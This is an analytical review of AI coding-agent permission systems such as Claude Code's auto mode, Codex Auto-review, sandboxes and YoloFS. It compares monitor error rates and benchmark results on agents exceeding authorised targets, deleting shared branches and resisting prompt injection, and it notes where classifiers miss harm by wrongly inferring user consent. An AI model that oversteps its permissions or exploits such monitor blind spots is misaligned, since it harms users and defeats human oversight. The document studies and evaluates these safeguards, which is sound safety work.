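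Checks also take time when they block nothing. The approver in *Shall We Approve?* took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision. At that speed, 200 checks would add about 11 minutes to a session. The delay matters little if the agent is working overnight, but a developer waiting for the result may find it as annoying as a few prompts.

The limits on blocks are one reason not to use the fast filter alone, even though it would have fewer misses and a false block usually requires only a retry. At the filter's 8.5% false-block rate, false blocks alone would reach the limit of twenty after about 235 checked actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. The 8.5% rate would also give about a 10% chance of three false blocks in a row within 200 actions. The fast filter alone would therefore keep sending users back to the permission prompts that auto mode is supposed to replace.

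### An independent test on ambiguous requests

Outside researchers found much higher error rates when they gave auto mode harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they covered, and whether they involved a low-impact or high-impact system.

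In one case, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the cluster also contains similar jobs that the agent must leave alone. The researchers set a fixed rule that permitted only targets with the right ticket, owner and environment. They ran the agent in isolated containers with simulated tools. Claude Opus then judged whether each change the agent attempted stayed within the permitted targets.

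| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| All 253 attempted changes | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) |
| The 160 changes that the classifier checked | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |

The other 93 changes were exempt from checking. Counting them lowers the false-positive rate, since auto mode can't wrongly block an action it doesn't check, but raises the miss rate.

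The classifier blocked 30% of the dangerous actions it checked and 32% of the harmless ones. Across the whole benchmark, an action it blocked was therefore no more likely to be dangerous than one it allowed.

The classifier did better on some tasks than others. On computing jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 dangerous actions and 6 of 57 harmless ones. On service restarts, it blocked 1 of 4 dangerous actions and 13 of 40 harmless ones. It was also stricter on high-impact systems, where the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8% while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. An engineer working on production systems may therefore get far more false blocks than one working on a test copy, with little added protection.

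The 22 false positives probably represent fewer than 22 separate misjudgements. When the classifier blocked a command that restarted several services, the agent often tried again with one service at a time, and each further block counted as another false positive. The harness also counts each of these blocks, so a single misjudgement can lead to three consecutive blocks and bring back the prompts.

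Ji and colleagues also compared auto mode with bypass mode on the same requests. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode and 38 in bypass mode. Auto mode had five more successes than bypass mode on service restarts, although the classifier correctly blocked only one action in that group. With only one run per request, much of the difference is probably chance. For the same reason, the results don't show that the false blocks stopped the agent from finishing its work.

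### How one classifier can have both error rates

False-positive rates of 0.4% in one test and 31.9% in another could both be right, because the rate depends on which harmless actions the classifier is tested on. Suppose that 1% of the harmless actions in ordinary work are as hard to judge as those in AmPermBench, and the classifier blocks 32% of them. If it blocks 0.1% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate is about 0.4%.

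The average false-block rate over ordinary work is therefore a poor guide for people whose work is mostly borderline. If the classifier blocked 32% of an engineer's harmless actions, she would have about a 36% chance of three false blocks in a row within 20 such actions. If it blocked 0.4%, the chance would be about one in a million. Both figures assume that blocks are independent, so they understate the risk when an agent retries similar commands.

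The two sets of dangerous actions also differ. The 52 in Anthropic's test were actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. This leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which are likely to be the subtle ones, so the 17% miss rate may be too low for dangerous actions in general. AmPermBench has the opposite bias, because its designers placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Ji and colleagues therefore warn against comparing their miss rate with the 17%.

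The classifier also had less information than the people and models who labelled its decisions, because it doesn't receive the results of the agent's tool calls, such as a lookup of who owns a job. Anthropic withholds these results mainly because they could contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Some errors in AmPermBench may therefore result from this protection, since no classifier could have reliably judged ownership without them.

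AmPermBench tested auto mode as it worked in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, including whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Better context could reduce both misses and false alarms, but the stricter classifier may also block more harmless work. The August post gives no updated false-positive rate.

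### False alarms from other monitors

Security testing is another difficult case for monitors, because an agent is allowed to attack some systems but not others. For *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), five professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, labeled 4,897 tool calls from agents doing this work. The tasks tempted agents to exceed their limits, and 7.7% of the calls did. The researchers then tested eight AI models as monitors, giving them different amounts of context.

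The table gives some of the results, with false-positive rates calculated from the published precision, the share of calls flagged and the 7.7% base rate.

| Monitor | What it saw besides the proposed call and a general policy | Harmless calls flagged | Violations missed |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The user's request | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | The user's request and earlier tool calls | 7.2% | 12.8% |
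| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The user's request | 9.2% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The user's request and earlier tool calls | 2.5% | 57.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Nothing | 0.1% | 100% |

The monitor in the last row has by far the lowest false-positive rate, but it is useless because it let almost everything through. Without the request, it could not identify which systems were off limits.

Anthropic found the opposite when it hid the user's messages from auto mode's classifier. With the messages hidden, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The difference probably comes from the instructions. The classifier's instructions treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so removing the user's messages makes it stricter. The monitors in ScopeJudge had only general ground rules.

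In ScopeJudge, the closest match to auto mode is Sonnet 4.6 with the request and earlier calls. Auto mode's classifier ran on the same model with similar information when Anthropic published its error rates, which were 0.4% for false positives and 17% for misses. Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate in ScopeJudge was about six times as high, and its miss rate was more than three times as high. The instructions and actions were different, so this is further evidence that error rates don't carry over well from one setting to another.

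Caldwell and colleagues recommend using Opus 4.8 as the monitor, and giving it the user's request, for high-stakes work where a missed violation is unacceptable and the team can handle the extra alerts. This monitor flags 19% of all calls, or about nine in an average run of 49, and fewer than four of those nine are real violations. If a person reviews each flag, the recommendation depends on them reading the ninth as carefully as the first. The benchmark scores only the monitor, so it doesn't measure reviewers' attention.

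Some monitors flag an agent's decisions for the user to review instead of blocking them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested three models in this role. For each of three types of case, the models had to distinguish 50 samples that contained a decision worth reporting from 50 that did not. False-positive rates ranged from 12% to 88%.

The type closest to everyday use came from real coding sessions. The models received either the raw record or a version that grouped the evidence by activity.

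| Monitor | Raw record: correct alerts | Raw record: false alarms | Organised evidence: correct alerts | Organised evidence: false alarms |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

Given the raw record, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert for nearly every session, whether or not there was anything to report. The other two raised fewer alerts but were only slightly better at telling which sessions had something to report. With 50 samples in each group, each percentage could be off by as much as 14 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

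These false-alarm rates are far higher than auto mode's 0.4%, but they are measured per session, while auto mode's is per action. Under the earlier assumptions, a rate of 0.4% per action produces at least one false block in 55% of sessions with 200 checked actions, which is a higher per-session rate than Kimi K3's or GLM-5.3's. However, a false block that the agent handles by itself takes much less of the user's attention than a report she has to read.

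### Disagreement over what counts as a false positive

All of these rates depend on someone's decision that an action was harmless, and even experts disagree about that. The five expert testers in Caldwell and colleagues' study were unanimous on 88.1% of the calls. They split on the other 11.9%, or about 580 calls, which is more than the roughly 380 that the majority labelled as violations.

This much disagreement among the experts limits how low a false-positive rate the benchmark can measure. When the researchers scored each expert against the majority of the others, the average was 0.78 on a measure that combines precision with the share of violations caught. If both were 78%, an expert would have flagged about 1.8% of the calls that most of the others considered harmless, more than four times the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic reports for auto mode. No monitor, however good,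 could reliably demonstrate a rate of 0.4% against such labels.

Written rules remove most of this disagreement, but the same block can be judged differently under different rules. One request in AmPermBench is only that a job "could use attention". If the agent cancels the right job, Ji and colleagues count the action as harmless and any block as a false positive. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat a remark like "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order, so the block might be correct under Anthropic's rules.

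This could change the results considerably. If half of the 22 false positives became correct blocks under stricter rules, the overall false-positive rate would fall from 19.8% to 11%. But some of the actions that auto mode allowed would also count as dangerous, which would add to its misses. Like the people who label its decisions, the classifier has difficulty judging consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its own data, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

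A human checked 50 of the AI judge's labels in AmPermBench and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 points, so mistakes in applying the rule matter little here. The check can't show whether the rule matches what users want, because the human and the AI judge both used the same rule.

For the real coding sessions, Sun and colleagues instead identified decisions worth reporting from objections that users raised later, which the monitors couldn't see. This ties the label to something a real person cared about. But people object only to what they notice. If an agent deletes old data and the user never finds out, she won't complain, and a monitor's warning about the deletion could be counted as a false alarm.

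The 0.4% figure also has a labelling problem, because Anthropic does not explain how it decided which of the 10,000 calls were harmless. If it treated all ordinary traffic as harmless, some of the roughly 40 blocks may have been correct, which would make the true rate lower. If it judged the calls by the classifier's own strict rules, users would probably consider more of the blocks mistaken.

What a benchmark should count may also depend on its purpose. To test how well a classifier judges authorisation, researchers should leave out correct blocks that merely annoy the user. To study fatigue, they should count every time the monitor interrupts a person, because correct warnings and false alarms both tire Turan's simulated reviewer. A benchmark could serve both purposes by recording the request, the action, the reason for the label and whether a person had to respond. Caldwell's team has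 released its labelled data, so others can recount its false positives under a different definition. They can't do this with Anthropic's post, because it gives only totals.

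## Comparisons of designs that interrupt people less

A harness can interrupt people much less often by letting a second model answer the permission prompts, limiting what commands can reach, or making the agent's changes easy to undo. But a harness that approved everything would interrupt people even less, so a drop in prompts means little without a comparison of the harm that gets through.

### Serious harm under manual approval and auto mode

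Anthropic made the only such comparison for auto mode in real use. It used flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 and found that serious unrequested harm was more common under manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Anthropic's figures for serious harm, 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, are shares of flagged sessions, and the result could reverse for all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. There would then be 63 manual sessions with serious harm and 72 in auto mode. Auto mode does better per session only if its sessions are flagged less than about 2.6 times as often. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates, and they could easily differ, because longer sessions contain more actions that might raise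 a flag. But longer sessions also get more work done, so counting harm per action would favour auto mode more than counting it per session.

People also chose their own mode, and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may have come from actions that nobody approved, because a saved rule for `python` skips the prompt in Manual mode but not the classifier in auto mode. The comparison may still reflect how people use the two modes, but it can't show that the classifier does better than a person who sees the prompt.

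Anthropic doesn't name the AI model that graded the sessions. That model could share the classifier's tendency to infer consent the user never gave, in which case it would count some unrequested harm as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence that the classifier stops more than people do, because both judged the same commands.

### Longer runs and more pull requests

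Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If this is an average, a few very long runs could account for most of the increase. Suppose the agent used to stop every two minutes. If 96% of stretches stayed that short and 4% became seven-hour overnight runs, like one an engineer at Nuro describes, the average would rise to about 19 minutes.

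Some of the avoided interruptions may also have been useful. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In the opening example, asking which branches the user meant could have kept the shared branches from being deleted. Anthropic treated such questions as a form of oversight in its study of autonomy, so a longer gap between interruptions can mean less oversight as well as fewer needless prompts.

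Anthropic claims that, among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic doesn't specify the comparison, which could be with colleagues who stayed in another mode or with the same people before they switched. Early adopters may already have been the heaviest users, and better models could have raised output over the same months.

Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, 25% more pull requests isn't necessarily 25% more finished work, because pull requests vary in size and colleagues still have to review them. A team that used to review 40 a week would now have 50 to review, so auto mode may save pull request authors some attention but require more from reviewers.

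Permission prompts may not account for most of the time agents spend waiting, either. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that in a study of Anthropic's staff, agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to reply. Auto mode is the default inside the company, so the agents were probably waiting mainly for instructions rather than permission.

### Auto mode as a default

Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. At launch, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. When auto mode became the default in August, Anthropic narrowed its advice, recommending that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

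Auto mode later became Claude Code's default on cloud providers as well. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the following week it would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic's documentation says that sessions still start in Manual mode by default in organisations configured for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. In recent versions, scripts that run Claude Code without a user present also start in Manual mode, and the harness denies any action that would need approval unless the script's author has provided for it. The documentation also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

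The usage figures for auto mode come from a period when people had to opt in, so they may not apply to those who got it by default. Developers who carefully reviewed each action could lose some protection from the change, while those who approved everything without reading have little to lose. People who never chose auto mode may also get more false blocks at first, until their organisation gives the classifier the list of trusted repositories and services that Anthropic asks for.

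Auto mode still follows explicit rules to ask, so users can keep prompts for the actions they care about most. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health who configured it not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Developers probably have more reason to read each prompt if only a few kinds of action trigger one.

### Codex's Auto-review

In Codex's Auto-review setting, a reviewer model rather than the user decides on requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as changing only the reviewer, since the agent gets no new permissions.

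Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user was therefore interrupted 3 times instead of 720, close to the 200-fold reduction they report overall.

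In another sample, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. This measures agreement with users, not accuracy. A reviewer that approved every request would have scored 100%, and if the users approved requests carelessly, some of the 0.9% that this reviewer rejected may have been requests the users should have rejected.

The reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic dangerous actions in which the agent overstepped, for example by transferring data or weakening security. It stopped 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that they often agreed with its rating. They give no result for people on the same cases, so the test can't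 show whether replacing users with the reviewer made Codex safer.

In a study commissioned by Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs compared the defences of Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, using versions of the products from July 2026.

| Product and model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |
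| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Claude Code, average of the latest models | Bypass mode | 0.09% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |

In Codex, about 69% fewer attacks succeeded with Auto-review than with full access. Full access also removes the sandbox, so not all of the reduction can be attributed to the reviewer. The reduction is much smaller than the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test might suggest. The two tests used different attacks, and some may have used actions that never went to the reviewer.

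Claude models resisted almost every attack even in bypass mode, so there were almost no successful attacks left for auto mode to block. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. No test condition had people answering prompts, so the results don't measure how either reviewer compares with a person.

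Codex and Claude Code also handle repeated blocks differently. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, while Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. A Codex user who disagrees with a denial can use `/approve` to authorise a single retry of that exact action, which the reviewer takes into account but can still refuse. This is a narrower response to a false alarm than turning off a whole sandbox to get one job done, as people in the case reports did.

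A monitor that rarely interrupts users can still annoy them by using up their usage allowance. A user on OpenAI's community forum asked, in *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, whether the reviews count against paid usage and how to disable them. In August, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on individual and Team plans for the classifier, which removes one reason to turn it off.

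### When a sandbox removes prompts and when it adds them

A sandbox makes it less important to know what a command like `python3 setup.py` will do. If the script can write only to the project folder and connect only to approved servers, the damage it can do is limited, so the harness can run it without asking the user.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. An agent under an attacker's control could use unrestricted network access to send out private keys, or unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

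Anthropic says that the reduction was safe but gives no count of harmful actions before and after. The argument for safety is that, in a sandbox, the operating system refuses writes outside the project even if the user is tired or a classifier has misjudged the request. This is a good argument about the harms that the sandbox covers, but the agent can still delete everything inside the project.

A sandbox can also cover less than users expect. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file tools and connections to outside services still run directly on the user's machine. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can leak data the agent can read. For example, if a developer allows connections to GitHub so that the agent can download packages, the agent might also be able to publish her customer records there.

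In a later post on containment, Anthropic says that it has put most of its engineering effort into such limits, but that many of its most surprising security failures occurred there. It does not treat classifiers as a complete answer either, because any probabilistic defence will miss something.

A sandbox is more annoying the more often the agent's work has to leave it. In OpenAI's snapshot, 7.2% of actions had to leave the sandbox. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions a day would generate 36 prompts if a person had to approve each exit. Work that needs a graphics processor or an outside database could generate many more. The sandbox can also slow the agent down. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Codex averaged 1.8 tool calls per simple file task, compared with 1.0 for Claude Code without a sandbox. Codex made more calls because it often tried a command inside the sandbox, failed, asked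 for permission and ran it again.

Vendors and users can reduce these prompts without removing the sandbox. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI advises changing the sandbox's boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. For example, a user can make one extra folder writable or allow the exact command `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests.

### Undoing damage with YoloFS

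A harness has less need to ask before a deletion that the user can reverse. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent sees its edits and deletions as if they had happened, but the real files don't change. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong, but it can't accept its own changes. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them.

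To test it, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a script meant to format code also deleted documentation and rewrote source files. Claude Code noticed the changes, restored the previous snapshot, and only then read the script and recognised it as destructive.

With YoloFS, Claude Code corrected the damage itself in 8 of the 11 tasks. Without it, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user first in the other. With so few tasks, the true correction rate on tasks like these could be from about 39% to 94%. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. An agent might overlook one deletion among the thousands of files that change when it builds a large program.

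In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the request. One script copied source files to a deployment folder and then deleted the originals, and the agent took this for normal deployment. The real files were still safe, but would stay safe only if the user noticed the deletion in the final review, and nobody tested whether users would notice.

Zhong and colleagues also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation such as copying or deleting, to count how often the user had to respond before the agent could continue.

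| Harness | User interactions per task | Tasks completed correctly |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0.4 | 99% |
| Codex | 0.4 | 100% |
| Claude Code | 0.9 | 98% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1.3 | 96% |
| Gemini CLI | 2.2 | 75% |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's interactions by more than half, with about the same success rate. Codex's sandbox did equally well on this measure, though it has no comparable way to undo changes inside the project.

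The count for YoloFS leaves out the final review. If every task needed its own review, the total would be 1.4 interactions per task, more than for Claude Code alone. But one review can cover a whole session, so for 20 such tasks YoloFS would need about 9 interactions, including the review, and Claude Code about 18. However, the review may take much longer than answering a prompt. A program also answered all the prompts in this test, so the results don't show how carefully a person would read the prompts or the review.

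YoloFS can undo a file deletion because it still has the original. Restoring the user's files doesn't help if a password or key has leaked, because someone else already has a copy. The user would have to replace the leaked password or key.

YoloFS asks the user before it lets the agent read sensitive files. Suppose the agent builds a program that depends on a malicious package, and the package tries to read the user's private key for logging in to her servers. YoloFS pauses the read and shows her which file the package is trying to open. She can refuse once or for all future attempts, and if she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS blocks the read. She still gets a prompt, but a request to read a private key is much easier to judge than a command to build a program.

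Of the incidents and attacks in Zhong and colleagues' collection of public reports, 44% involved unwanted writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Undo could in principle help with the first two, or 83% of the total. But the researchers collected only reports about files, so the 83% overstates the share of all agent damage that a file system could reverse. A file system can't restore branches on a shared server or rows in a remote production database, or recall an email the agent has sent.

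### Whether users know less about what the agent did

Users who get fewer prompts may know less about what their agents have done. In the opening example, a developer who read every prompt could have noticed the deletion of the shared branches before it happened. In auto mode, if the classifier missed it, she might not find out until a colleague complained.

People don't learn much from approval prompts. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a command often doesn't show what it will do. A user may learn more from the list of changes in YoloFS than from 50 approvals, because the list shows the commands' effects. Codex keeps transcripts of its automatic reviews, but few developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they audit agents' actions.

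Reading everything an agent produces is also becoming unrealistic. According to the Anthropic staff study that Inc. Russia describes, even a non-technical employee would need an estimated half of her working time to read what her agents produce in a day.

Even if people leave routine actions to the monitor and concentrate on the important decisions, they may not judge those decisions independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a policy question with an AI coding agent. For each of four choices about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this, and they followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

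When the researchers later asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This is a reason to doubt that asking people fewer, bigger questions will make them independent checks on the agent. The trial doesn't show that people would accept a dangerous proposal, because both options were defensible and following the agent wasn't a mistake.

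None of these comparisons measured what users knew about a session after it ended. Researchers could give people the same task in either Manual mode or auto mode, then ask them what the agent deleted, installed or sent, and check their answers against the log.

### Whether a tolerable monitor misses too much

A monitor may also interrupt people less because it misses problems. In a post about the design of an AI model that reviews code, OpenAI says it chose to find somewhat fewer real problems because people bypass a system that is slow, noisy or cumbersome.

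Auto mode makes a similar trade-off. On the real cases in Anthropic's test, its fast filter alone would have stopped about 93% of dangerous actions, while the full classifier stopped 83% with far fewer false blocks. The full classifier stops more dangerous actions overall only if the filter's false blocks would lead users to switch the filter off for at least 11% more of their work (1 − 83 ÷ 93.4). That seems possible, since a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode in June 2026. But a false block usually makes the agent retry without involving the user, so fewer people might switch off the filter than switch off permission prompts, though nobody has published a direct test.

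A monitor that interrupts people less can also let through more harm in total, because it makes it easier to run agents for longer. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 910 dangerous commands and the classifier allowed 116, about an eighth as many. The classifier's advantage would disappear if auto mode led developers to run agents for eight times as long and dangerous actions stayed just as frequent. A developer who goes from running one session for eight hours a day to running three around the clock increases her agents' hours ninefold.
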